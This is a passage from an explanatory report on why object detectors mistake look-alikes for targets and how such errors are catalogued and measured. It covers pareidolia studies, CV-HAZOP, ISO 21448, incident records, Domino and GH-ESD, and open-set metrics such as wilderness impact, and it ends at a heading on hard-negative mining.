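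As expected, similarity also made unknown classes harder to tell from known ones. On ImageNet, the raw score separated the two 82% of the time for an easier set of unknown classes, but only 73% of the time for a set closer to the known classes. Lang (2024) calls this tendency the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. Consistent with this, Montoya and colleagues found that object detectors mistake unknown objects for known classes more often when the objects resemble those classes.

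That last kind of evidence is fairly weak, though, because almost any theory would predict that similar things are harder to tell apart. The blurring experiment tests the hypothesis more directly, but blurring preserves an object's outline, so the experiment can miss features that respond only to the outline.

The hypothesis is compatible with the high confidence that Hein and colleagues measured on noise, even though noise should contain few familiar features. They measured softmax confidence, which depends on how each class's raw score compares with the others, so it can be high even when every raw score is low.

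Newer methods show that a system can use evidence of something else. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build on CLIP, a model that measures how well images match text. Their score compares an image with the names of known classes and with a list of other names:

score = match with known names ÷ (match with known names + match with other names)

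If "road" is on the second list, an image of a road loses points for looking like a road, not just for lacking the ends of a barn. This is compatible with Dietterich and Guyer, who attribute the limitation to training data without the new classes, because CLIP learned from a very wide range of captioned images and roads are not new to it. But Li and colleagues report that CLIP-based methods still misclassify objects that closely resemble a known class, so they fine-tune the model on artificial examples of such objects.

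### Faces in objects

People see faces in clouds, wood grain and power sockets, a phenomenon called pareidolia. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) uses pareidolia to study how training data affects false detections.

Researchers searched a huge collection of web images with phrases such as "accidental faces" and removed any that showed a real human or animal face. One annotator marked the illusory faces in the roughly 5,000 images that remained and recorded details such as how hard each face was to spot and what it most resembled.

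The researchers tested RetinaFace, a leading face detector trained on photographs of people, and it found few of the illusory faces. They then trained it further on different kinds of faces. The table shows average precision, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. Here the illusory faces count as targets, so a higher figure means the detector accepted more of them.

| Further training | Smaller version | Larger version |
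|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

The comparison with extra human faces rules out further training alone as the cause of the increase. Animal faces vary more in colour and structure, and a detector that accepts them also accepts more objects that only resemble faces. Widening the target class can therefore create look-alike errors even if the background stays the same.

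Hamilton and colleagues say that animal faces close about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. In the table, the figure is 50% for the larger version but only 29% for the smaller one. They suggest that people see so many false faces partly because our ancestors needed to notice animals. The experiment shows that this mechanism works in a detector, but its role in human evolution remains a hypothesis.

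They also modelled when a random pattern is most likely to resemble a face. Suppose a face needs four features, such as two eyes, a nose and a mouth, each in its own region. Each kind of feature appears at random, on average λ times per region. To look like a face, every region must contain exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three:

probability of a false face = λ⁴ × e^(−16λ)

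If λ is small, the image is unlikely to contain all four features, and if it is large, extra features will probably spoil the arrangement. The probability peaks at about 1 in 14,000 when λ = ¼, which means an average of one feature of any kind per region. It falls to about 1 in 360,000 at λ = 0.05 and 1 in 9 million at λ = 1.

To test this prediction, the researchers showed 14 people images of random noise, from very smooth to very fine, and asked how many faces they saw. People reported the most faces at a medium level of detail. The retrained face detectors and an older detector that works differently showed a similar peak. If the same reasoning applies to buildings, both bare desert and dense clutter should cause fewer false detections than moderately detailed terrain, but the study covered only faces.

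A follow-up, *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026), found that a wrong answer about a look-alike may have little to do with the resemblance. The study used 4,536 of the images, and RetinaFace accepted about 1% of the marked regions as faces. But when six general vision models had to choose a category, three of them chose "Human" for about half of the illusory faces annotated as animal, cartoon-like or otherwise non-human.

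Chen and colleagues then cut 400 of the regions into 64 tiles and shuffled them, which destroyed the face. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Human" for 59% of the intact regions and 25% of the shuffled ones, so its answer depended partly on the face. Qwen2-VL's rate rose from 51% to 59% after shuffling, and it also answered "Human" for every patch of plain colour. Both are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current systems, but the test would work on them.

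### When people make the same mistake

Training data is a less likely cause if people can't classify the image either. The illusory faces aren't ambiguous in this sense, because someone who sees a face in a power socket still knows it is a socket.

The mixed images from the texture experiments were often ambiguous. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the objects in them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, people scored 0.73 for shapes but 0.29 for textures. For a new set of images they designed to be clearer, the scores were 0.98 and 0.80. Some of the networks' "errors" on the original images may therefore be due more to the ambiguity of the images than to the networks.

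By contrast, the images that Burgert and colleagues cut into 36 tiles still contained enough information for people, so the images themselves don't explain the older network's failure. People kept 76% of their accuracy even though they saw each image for only a fifth of a second, while the network kept 28%.

Identifying an object can depend on how much of the scene is visible. Someone who saw only a 33-metre stretch from the middle of a road might also call it a barn roof, but would not make that mistake with the whole photograph. Google's labellers likewise needed paths and shadows to tell thatched roofs from trees. Some letters that fooled the digit network, such as a handwritten O, may be impossible to tell from a digit without the rest of the word.

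When the target and the look-alike are the same in everything the detector receives, more labelled examples of the same kind won't help much. For example, a barn and a row of parked trailers can both be long, pale and closed at both ends. If the detector receives only those three features, no rule can separate them. It would need another feature, a wider view or a different sensor.

To find out whether an image is ambiguous, researchers can show people exactly what the detector received, without telling them what it reported, and ask them to identify the object. If people answer correctly, the image contained the information needed to identify it. If they don't, the image may still contain that information in a form that people can't use, such as small differences between bands of infrared light.

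## How are look-alikes catalogued?

A developer can investigate why a detector confuses roads with barns only after someone notices the confusion. Facebook's researchers noticed theirs by looking over maps of whole countries, which is slow and depends on who is looking. A catalogue lets developers start from problems that other people have imagined or seen. Some catalogues list possible problems before any testing, and others collect cases that harmed people. Software can also sort a detector's own errors into groups.

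### A checklist from the chemical industry

Chemical engineers use a hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, to work out how a plant could fail. They divide the plant into parts, list the properties of each part, and combine every property with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". They then ask what would happen in each case, such as "more pressure" in a pipe.

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, adapted this procedure to computer vision. They divided the path of light from its source to the software into seven parts: light sources, the air or other medium, single objects, several objects together, the lens, the camera's electronics and the algorithm. The parts had 52 properties in total, and pairing each property with each of 17 guide words gave the experts 884 combinations to interpret. Some combinations meant nothing and others had several meanings,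 and after a year the experts had 947 entries. By 2023, the online list had grown to 1,470 entries (Zendel, 2023, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*).

One of the original entries describes a look-alike:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part of the process | Several objects together |
| Property | Reflectance |
| Guide word | Close |
| Meaning | A reflecting object is closer to the camera than expected |
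| Consequence | Reflections are larger than expected |
| Hazard | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |

A pedestrian reflected in a shop window would be an example of a look-alike. In another catalogue entry, light reflecting inside the lens projects the aperture's outline onto the image, and the algorithm mistakes the outline for an object.

Zendel and colleagues defined a hazard as anything that causes a loss of information, such as glare or darkness. This definition fits look-alikes poorly, because a detector may mistake a road for a barn even in a sharp, well-lit photograph, where no information is lost. An analyst could reach the same confusion through the guide word "part of", by imagining trees that hide both ends of a stretch of road and leave a pale, closed strip. But the analyst would first have to think of roads, which the guide word doesn't mention.

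The researchers then used the checklist to examine three sets of test images for stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing the views from two cameras. They judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to that task. The most varied set contained only about a quarter of these (76). In the areas that the experts had marked as hazardous, six algorithms had error rates between 5% and 123% higher than in the images as a whole, depending on the algorithm and the set. The experts could therefore predict where an algorithm would make more errors. However, the experiment measured errors in distance, not false detections.

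### Toys, an anthill and an aquarium

In *WildDash* (2018), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues turned the checklist into a set of test images for software that labels every pixel of a road scene. They kept the hazards that a single frame could show and looked for examples in dashcam videos on YouTube. Many hazards had too few examples to test separately, so the researchers merged them into ten clusters, such as blur, overexposure, fog and rain, and dirt or reflections on the windscreen.

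Each image was labelled to show whether each cluster was absent, mild or severe, so a developer can see which conditions lower a network's score the most. The best of three networks had an average overlap score of 32% on images without overexposure and 17% on images with severe overexposure.

After the merging, no cluster covers objects that resemble a target. The closest, "variations", covers unusual members of a class, which are more likely to cause missed detections than false ones.

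WildDash also has 15 negative test images, which the software isn't expected to be able to handle. The entry for image wd0153 reads "Abstract road scene with toys". Others show an anthill, an aquarium, a white wall and a street turned upside down. A network gets credit for marking such an image as invalid, or for giving a label that is still correct, such as "road" in the upside-down street.

The best network scored 27% on the negative images, close to its 30% on the ordinary ones. A network trained only on streets in German and Swiss cities scored 7% and 15%, respectively. But most of the negative images look nothing like a road scene, so the toys come closest to testing look-alikes. The second version of WildDash has more than 20 times as many test images as the first. Its negative tests also check for false positives, and *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives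 a blank frame as an example. A network that rejects a blank frame may still accept a toy car, just as the digit network that learned to reject noise still accepted handwritten letters.

### Triggering conditions on the road

Carmakers have a more formal procedure. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers dangers that arise when a system works as its developers built it, but its specification or performance is not good enough for the situation. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes such a weakness and sets off dangerous behaviour.

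The standard gives a framework and guidance, and each manufacturer has to identify the conditions that matter for its own system. The Tesla owner's report of a billboard with a stop sign on it shows what an entry could contain:

- **Triggering condition:** a billboard beside the road shows a life-like stop sign.
- **Weakness:** the detector can't distinguish a picture of a sign from a sign.
- **Dangerous behaviour:** the car stops in the middle of the road.
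- **Possible harm:** another car hits it from behind.

Unlike the CV-HAZOP checklist, this format records what the vehicle does after the mistake. Developers judge whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable. If it isn't, ISO's options include modifying the system, restricting when it operates and handing control back to the driver.

According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a manufacturer has to show that its car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet dangerous scenarios that nobody has identified. A list of conditions helps with the known scenarios, but the manufacturer can't tell from it how many conditions are missing.

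In *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) found that no mature method existed for systematically identifying triggering conditions, and built a tool that links scenarios, weaknesses and dangerous manoeuvres. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, and a second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

Researchers have also published taxonomies of corner cases, which are rare or unexpected situations that a driving system may handle badly. Jasmin Breitenstein and colleagues proposed one in 2020 with five levels: faults in the pixels, a change of surroundings such as a different country, unknown objects, familiar objects in unusual places or numbers, and unusual sequences of events. The truck carrying traffic lights fits the fourth level well. The low moon that a Tesla mistook for a yellow light is harder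 to place, because the moon is neither rare nor in an unusual position. A taxonomy of unusual situations can easily leave out everyday objects that resemble a target.

### What an incident record contains

Incident databases start from events that have already happened. The Kenwood High School case is AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250*, which contains these details, among others:

| Field | Entry |
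|---|---|
| Date | 20 October 2025 |
| Description | A gun-detection system reportedly misidentified a student's empty Doritos bag as a firearm |
| Developer | Omnilert |
| Deployer | Baltimore County Public Schools |
| Harmed | Taki Allen, students at the school and others |
| Type of risk | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Main cause | AI |
| Intent | Unintentional |
| News reports collected | 3 |

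The record has no separate field for the target or the look-alike. Someone who wants every case of an object mistaken for a gun has to search the text for words such as "misidentified", and will miss cases that an editor worded differently. The risk type is too broad to help, since it covers almost any system that doesn't work well enough. Software also suggests similar incidents based on their wording. For Kenwood, it suggested a security robot that ran over a child and two cases of mistaken identity in facial recognition.

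Searching by organisation is easier. For instance, the AI Incident Database's *Parkville High School* page leads to the other Omnilert alert in the same county. An editor had also linked that alert to the Kenwood record by hand.

The records are also weak evidence of causes. The Kenwood description does not mention that staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, and software classified the main cause as "AI". OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025), an entry in a separate AI incident monitor, likewise states that the false alert "directly led to" the student being handcuffed. A developer who relied on either entry might retrain the detector on snack bags and leave the confusing text messages unchanged.

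These records also can't be used to calculate an error rate. Suppose again that 5,000 Omnilert alerts reached the Baltimore County district in two years. The Kenwood and Parkville incidents would be one for every 2,500 alerts. That ratio would undercount false alarms, because staff dismissed nearly all the other alerts after looking at an image, which left journalists nothing to report. A false-alarm rate would also require the number of camera frames in which the software correctly found no gun, which the records don't include.

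The number of recorded incidents also depends on news coverage. The Parkville search came 18 days after the one at Kenwood, when the system was already controversial locally. Police found no gun and handcuffed nobody, so a similar search a year earlier might have gone unreported. Errors that harm no one, such as most of the false barn detections in South Dakota, are unlikely to appear in these databases.

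### Grouping errors with Domino

A detector's own mistakes are a more complete record, provided someone has labelled the test images, but there may be thousands of these mistakes. In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Domino, a three-step method that groups a classifier's errors and names each group.

First, Domino uses a model such as CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. CLIP can do the same with text, and it places an image of a road close to the words "a road".

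Second, Domino looks for groups of images that have similar embeddings, the same true label and the same answer from the classifier. It rates how well an image fits a group with a product of probabilities:

fit = group's share of images × P(embedding) × P(true label)^γ × P(classifier's answer)^γ

Each P is the probability of that value within the group. A small γ produces groups of images that look alike, and a large γ produces groups of images on which the classifier makes the same mistake. In the bird example, empty skies form a group because they look alike and the classifier labels them "bird" when their true label is "no bird".

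Third, Domino names the group. It subtracts the average embedding of the most common true class from the group's average embedding, then picks the phrase that best matches the difference. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for tarmac and one for grass. If a group of false barns averages (0.9, 0.3) and all images without barns average (0.1, 0.4), the difference is (0.8, −0.1). Domino scores each phrase by multiplying its embedding by this difference, number by number, and adding the results. "A road", at (1, 0), scores 0.8 and "a field", at (0, 1), scores −0.1, so Domino names the group "a road".

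Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they already knew of a group on which the model did poorly, such as a rare subclass or one with many wrong labels. Domino identified the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the group's correct name first in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of weakness. When the weakness came from a misleading correlation, however, Domino did worse than a much simpler method that only sorted images by their true label and the model's answer. The researchers warned that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, because a model may fail on groups that the tool does not find.

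### Descriptions first, then errors

Domino groups whole images, but a street photograph may contain ten correctly detected cars and one dumpster reported as a truck. Newer methods work on individual detections. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) applied one to pedestrian detection and showed sample images from each group so readers could judge whether the images belonged together. Zhang and colleagues measured how well their method, GH-ESD, recovered known groups of errors.

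GH-ESD reverses Domino's order by writing the descriptions first. A language model lists situations in which a detector might fail, such as dumpsters that look like trucks. Another model describes regions of the test images, and the language model turns recurring features into more descriptions. A vision-language model then answers whether each detection matches each description, and the method converts its raw scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

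match = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

Raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give a match of 0.88. To test whether errors become more common as the match increases, GH-ESD fits straight lines to small runs of examples and uses the steepest one. A run can contain as few as five examples, so some descriptions could pass by chance. But a stricter version that required a statistically significant correlation performed about equally well.

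To test the method, three researchers defined 21 groups of detection errors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking the examples for these and 21 further groups of outlining errors. For each group, the score is the share of the method's ten best matches that really belong to it. GH-ESD averaged 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. It did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false positives (0.64), which include the look-alikes:

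| Known group | Examples | Closest description from GH-ESD | Correct among the best ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumpster reported as a truck | 604 | Dumpsters or large bins that look like a truck | 10 |
| Red traffic sign reported as a stop sign | 2,449 | Red octagonal object near stop sign | 10 |
| Trailer reported as a truck | 242 | Trailers that look like a truck | 7 |
| Artificial face reported as a face | 305 | Objects resembling faces | 4 |
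| Stroller reported as a bicycle | 33 | Folding bicycle | 2 |

The last row shows how loose a match can be. A developer who read "folding bicycle" would probably not guess that the detector had trouble with strollers.

The test was also easier than real use because the researchers replaced every prediction outside the defined groups with the correct answer, which removed scattered errors that could have interfered with the method. In a separate check, 90% of the known groups had a relevant description, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that judged relevance, had also helped write the descriptions.

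Most of GH-ESD's success came from the language model's initial list. The method scored 0.62 with that list alone and 0.21 with only the descriptions drawn from the images. Automatic discovery therefore still depends heavily on a person or a model imagining the problem in advance, as CV-HAZOP did. But GH-ESD can check a guess against thousands of detections within minutes or hours, whereas the experts behind CV-HAZOP needed a year to write their list and more time to search for examples.

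The method can check only for look-alikes that appear in the test photographs, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A language model might well list bare ground as a possible look-alike for a poultry barn. But if all the photographs came from the Delmarva Peninsula, they might contain no bare ground like the two patches in Wyoming, and the method would discard that candidate for lack of examples.

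## How is a detector tested for look-alike errors?

Like GH-ESD, any test can find only the look-alikes in its images. Ordinary accuracy tests contain few of them.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Developers usually compare detectors on a benchmark, a shared set of labelled images. PASCAL VOC, a well-known one from 2007, covers 20 classes, including people, cows and bottles. Its creators collected about 10,000 photographs from Flickr and used half for training and half for testing. The two halves therefore show similar scenes, and a detector that learned to ignore the background in the training photographs will mostly ignore it in the test photographs.

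Look-alikes appear in such a set only by chance and, like the roads in the county example, have little effect on the overall score.

The number of targets in the test also affects the score. The VOC test photographs contain 4,528 people but only 244 cows. One leading detector of the time had an average precision of 41% for people and 21% for cows. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, recalculated precision as if every class had about 743 objects:

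normalised precision = (recall × 743) ÷ (recall × 743 + number of false detections)

The figure for people fell to 21% and the figure for cows rose to 31%. The detector had seemed better at finding people because the test, a standard benchmark, contained so many of them. This is the same base-rate effect as in the barn example.

### Sorting false detections by cause

Hoiem and colleagues also sorted each detector's most confident false detections into four groups:

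- **Poor location:** the box overlaps a real target by too little (between 0.1 and 0.5), or duplicates a box that is already there.
- **Similar class:** the box is on an object from a related class, such as a cat reported as a dog.
- **Other class:** the box is on an object from an unrelated class in the benchmark.
- **Background:** the box is on anything else.

The table shows the results for the same detector.

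| Target classes | Poor location | Similar class | Other class | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 17% | 51% | 10% | 22% |
| Vehicles | 36% | 30% | 11% | 23% |
| Furniture | 19% | 17% | 35% | 29% |
| People | 56% | 10% | 12% | 22% |

Look-alikes can fall into any of the last three groups. The researchers defined "similar" by meaning, so all animals counted as similar to one another. The bottle detector often mistook people for bottles because a standing person and a bottle have similar outlines, but those errors were counted as "other class".

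The "background" group includes both unlabelled look-alikes and patches of grass or brickwork. If a detector has only one target class, as the poultry-barn detector does, every look-alike would be in this group, including roads reported as barns. Someone would still have to look at the images to separate the roads from the rest.

Removing every background error would have raised average precision by only about 2 percentage points for animals and 4 for vehicles. Hoiem and colleagues worried that researchers might abandon a good solution to one kind of error because it hardly changed the overall score.

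### How much would fixing one kind of error help?

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, turned this question into a standard measurement. Their software sorts errors into six types: poor location, wrong class, both at once, duplicates, background and missed objects. It then corrects all errors of one type and recalculates the score:

cost of an error type = average precision with that type corrected − original average precision

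Suppose an aerial photograph contains five barns and a detector reports six boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are on a barn, a barn, a road, a barn, a road and a fourth barn. The last box is badly placed, and the fifth barn has no box.

Average precision here is the average of one score per barn. Each barn's score is the precision at the point where the detector finds it, or zero if the detector never finds it correctly. The detector finds its first barn after one box, its second after two and its third after four, so the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.75. The average over five barns is 2.75 ÷ 5, or 55%.

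| Correction | Average precision | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | |
| Remove both roads | 60.0% | 5.0 points |
| Move the badly placed box | 68.3% | 13.3 points |
| Stop counting the missed barn | 68.8% | 13.8 points |

A third of the boxes are on roads, but removing them raises the score by only five points. The second box on a road doesn't lower the score, because the detector finds no barn correctly after it. A user who has to check every box would probably see the boxes on roads as a bigger problem.

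The order of the corrections also matters. If an analyst moves the badly placed box first, removing the roads then raises average precision from 68.3% to 80%, so the roads seem to lower it by 11.7 points instead of five. Some earlier tools corrected one error type after another in this way, which exaggerated the effect of the types they corrected last. Bolya and colleagues start from the original results each time, but the separate effects then don't add up to the total room for improvement.

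They also showed that a detector's overall score can improve even as false detections increase. When Mask R-CNN, a widely used model that outlines objects, was modified to score its outlines differently, its average precision rose from 58.1% to 58.3%. The average precision lost to poor location fell from 9.3 to 7.8 points, but the loss from mistaking background for objects rose from 4.5 to 5.1 points, and the loss from wrong classes rose from 3.1 to 3.6.

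Some apparent errors are correct detections of objects that nobody labelled. Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors on COCO, a benchmark with 80 classes, and attributed half of them to bad labels. In one photograph, the labellers had marked only some of the doughnuts. Other cases depended on how the class was defined, for example whether a mannequin counts as a person or a cat sculpture as a cat.

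### Measures for unknown objects

Researchers can also test a detector on kinds of objects it never learned. They often call these out-of-distribution objects "unknown". *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) proposed the first test of this kind for detectors. In some of its examples, detectors reported cows and horses, with scores of up to 0.96, in photographs of elephants and other objects outside the 20 VOC classes.

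Standard benchmarks penalise a detector for look-alike errors but don't separate them from false detections on random background textures. Dhamija and colleagues argued that the benchmarks therefore overestimate how well detectors work in the real world. They considered it unrealistic to expect a detector to reject every kind of non-target object, because no training set can include them all.

They also distinguished non-targets that appear in the training images, such as grass and sky, from those that appear only once the detector is in use. A test that includes only the second group would leave out look-alikes that were in the training images, such as roads for the poultry-barn detector.

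The simplest measure is the absolute open-set error, which is the number of unknown objects that a detector reports as a known class. Wilderness impact, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, measures how much these errors reduce precision:

wilderness impact = (precision on known objects ÷ precision with unknown objects included) − 1

Suppose a detector reports 100 objects in photographs of known classes and 80 are right, so its precision is 80%. The evaluator then adds photographs of unknown objects, and the detector wrongly reports 25 of those objects as known. Precision falls to 80 out of 125, or 64%, so the wilderness impact is 0.80 ÷ 0.64 − 1 = 0.25. Dividing the 25 new errors by the 100 original detections gives the same figure.

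These measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. *Objects in Semantic Topology* (2021) lists an absolute open-set error of 13,286 for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, but a wilderness impact of only 0.065. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani explain part of the difference in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022). Studies often count the absolute error among all boxes with a score of at least 0.05, including many that a user would never see, but usually calculate wilderness impact at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of known objects.

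Hosoya and colleagues calculated both measures over a range of thresholds and found that the detectors' ranking changed with the threshold. A result at one threshold may therefore be of little use to someone who plans to use a different one. Both measures also depend on the mix of test images. Doubling the number of photographs of the same kinds of unknown objects would roughly double both measures, even though the detector would be no worse.

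Deciding what counts as an unknown object can also be hard. A car's wheel, for example, could be an object or just part of the car. Hosoya and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only unknown members of a broad class, such as traffic signs. Unfamiliar signs are also more realistic look-alikes for a driver-assistance system than elephants are. The researchers divided 400 types of sign into groups that rarely appeared in the same photographs, to imitate regions with different signs, and treated the 230 types in the largest group as known.

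### The false-positive rate at 95% recall

Some systems add a filter that examines each detection and rejects it if it seems to be an unknown object. To test a filter, researchers set its cut-off so that it keeps 95% of the detections in photographs of known objects. They then measure how many detections it keeps in photographs that contain only unknown ones:

false-positive rate at 95% recall = detections of unknown objects that the filter keeps ÷ all detections of unknown objects

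A perfect filter would score 0%, and one that chose at random would score 95%.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, compared filters for a version of Faster R-CNN trained on the VOC classes. In COCO photographs without any of those classes, the detector reported 1,216 objects. A filter based on the detector's own confidence kept 72% of them, or about 876. Their new filter kept 44%, or about 537, the lowest share of the 14 methods.

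The 95% is an average, like the overall false-alarm rate in the barn example. An early version of the new filter used one cut-off for all boxes and rejected between 0.05% and 20% of known objects, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the image. Lee and colleagues reduced this variation by comparing each box only with similar ones.

Two more examples involve horses. The detector reported a giraffe as a horse with a score of 0.96, and the filter rejected it. But the filter accepted a zebra, which looked more like a horse. A single percentage for all unknown objects doesn't separate these cases, so a test needs to group the objects by how closely they resemble the target.

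### Near, far and farther objects

Montoya and colleagues built such a test, FindMeIfYouCan, from 7,767 photographs in COCO and another large collection, Open Images. They first removed photographs that contained objects from known classes, because a correct detection in one of them would have counted as an error.

The researchers then listed "near" classes for detectors trained on VOC. Zebras were near to horses, foxes and bears to dogs, leopards to cats, laptops to televisions, and beds to sofas. Software sorted photographs containing any near class into the near sets and the rest into the far sets, and people checked the results. The researchers added more photographs and inspected those too.

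The "farther" sets are for detectors trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. Montoya and colleagues compared the images using CLIP and found that the unknown objects in these sets were less similar to the driving scenes than even the far objects were to the VOC photographs.

| Similarity | Training data | COCO photographs | Open Images photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | VOC | 1,174 | 908 |
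| Far | VOC | 938 | 1,179 |
| Farther | BDD100K | 1,873 | 1,695 |

The absolute open-set error would be higher in a larger set, so the researchers divided it by the number of unknown objects:

normalised open-set error = unknown objects reported as a known class ÷ all labelled unknown objects

The next table shows this error for three detectors, each with a filter based on its own confidence. Each cell gives the COCO result first, then the Open Images result.

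| Detector | Near | Far | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 33.5%, 28.4% | 15.2%, 9.7% | 3.3%, 2.4% |
| YOLOv8 | 32.3%, 26.2% | 18.7%, 13.8% | 4.6%, 4.0% |
| RT-DETR | 2.9%, 24.6% | 2.3%, 10.8% | 15.4%, 7.2% |

Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 mistook near objects for known ones roughly two to three times as often as they did far objects. This is good evidence that similarity affects how often detectors make this mistake, because each detector had the same training and the same known classes in both tests.

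The older measure, the false-positive rate at 95% recall, did not show this difference. For Faster R-CNN with the same filter, it was 88.3% on near COCO objects and 88.0% on far ones. The measure covers only objects that the detector reports, and the detector reported many fewer of the far objects.

On COCO, RT-DETR went against the overall trend and made fewer errors on near objects than on farther ones. This is partly because the filter caught most of its errors on near objects. But with another filter, which flagged almost no unknown objects, RT-DETR still mistook 24% of near objects, 7.5% of far ones and 29% of farther ones. The farther test uses different training data, known classes and thresholds, so similarity is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

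Montoya and colleagues also counted how often the detectors and filters correctly marked an object as unknown. On average, this happened for about 14% of near objects and between 3% and 9% of farther ones, depending on the type of filter. The detectors overlooked most of the others. Overlooking an obstacle in front of a car could be dangerous, but a barn detector should overlook a road, so the normalised open-set error is the more useful result for look-alikes.

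The classes "near" a target don't always look like it. The near classes for dining tables include spoons, carrots and oranges, which belong on a table but don't look like one. A list based on meaning would also probably put roads far from barns, although the two can look very similar from above.

### Testing a suspected look-alike

If developers already suspect that roads cause false alarms, they can test the detector on roads directly. One way is to collect hard negatives, which are real images of objects that a detector tends to mistake for its target. Google's evaluators did this for buildings, and the researchers who studied illusory faces did it for faces.

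A collection of look-alike images is useful for comparing detectors, but it usually can't show how often a detector will make mistakes in use. If the images were chosen because an earlier detector misidentified them, a new detector may do much better on them and still make different mistakes that the collection doesn't cover.

Developers can also paste a look-alike into an ordinary image, or use an image generator to add one. The rest of the scene stays the same, so they can compare the detector's output before and after. Suppose a barn detector raises false alarms on 2 of 200 photographs of fields, and on 30 of them after the developers paste a section of road into each one.

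Pasted objects can have hard edges, the wrong shadows or an unlikely size, and the detector may respond to those flaws instead of the road. To check this, the developers could paste a piece of another field into each photograph in the same way. If that causes false alarms on 12 photographs, the pasting itself may explain 10 of the 28 additional false alarms in the road test.

The flaws could also make the detector ignore a road that it would mistake for a barn in a real photograph. Pasting in real barns would help test for this. If the detector misses most of them, its failure to flag pasted roads is weak evidence that it can tell roads from barns. Image generators can blend objects in more smoothly, but they may also change other parts of the scene or produce a road unlike any real one. Montoya and colleagues suggest adding generated objects to a future version of their benchmark, alongside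 the real ones.

A third kind of test changes the photograph in a way that should not affect the answer, such as rotating it or making it slightly darker. A road is still a road after such a change, so a detector that reports it as a barn only afterward has made a mistake. This kind of test needs no new labels, but it only checks whether the detector's answers are consistent, so it can't reveal a mistake that the detector makes every time, such as reporting the road as a barn at every angle.

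In one of two such tests of their filter, Lee and colleagues moved the edges of each box at random, giving the new boxes an average intersection over union of 0.64 with the originals. The objects were the same, so the results should have changed little. The filter's ability to rank known objects above unknown ones fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

They then moved the boxes to empty parts of the same photographs. With no object in the box, the filter should have ranked boxes from the "known" photographs higher only half the time. The result was within six points of 50% in three of four comparisons, but 73.5% in the fourth. The known and unknown photographs came from different collections, and the filter could partly tell them apart without the objects. Its score of 94.5% in the main version of that test therefore probably overstates how well it recognises unknown objects.

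### How many look-alikes are enough?

A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 different roads could still have an actual false-alarm rate above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of no false alarms on 300 roads would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make this result even less likely, so the test supports a rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

In general, after a test of n look-alikes without a false alarm, the highest plausible rate p is the solution to:

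(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large tests, p is roughly 3 ÷ n. The table applies this to the county with 20,000 patches of road.

| Upper limit on the false-alarm rate | Roads to test, with no false alarms | Expected false alarms in the county at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20 |

The county has 1,000 barns, and a test of 59 roads would not rule out 1,000 false alarms. If the detector raises one false alarm on 300 roads, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The developers would need to test about 475 roads, with no more than one false alarm, to bring the limit back to 1%.

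The calculation assumes the examples are independent and resemble the roads the detector will be used on. Thirty patches from each of ten roads count as fewer than 300 independent examples, because patches of the same road share its colour, width and surroundings. The same is true of 300 photographs with the same picture of a road pasted into each. If the developers retrain the detector on the roads it got wrong, they need new roads for the next test.

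The limit applies only to the kinds of look-alikes in the test. Suppose the 300 examples are 290 roads and ten rows of parked trailers, and the detector rejects them all. The upper limit is about 1% for roads but 26% for trailers. If the test contains no railways, which also misled the poultry-barn detector, it sets no limit for them.

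## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

Developers whose barn detector mistakes roads for barns can retrain it on roads labeled as non-barns, or leave it unchanged and add a step that rejects doubtful detections. Either approach usually reduces false alarms but can also make the system miss real barns.

### Hard-negative mining

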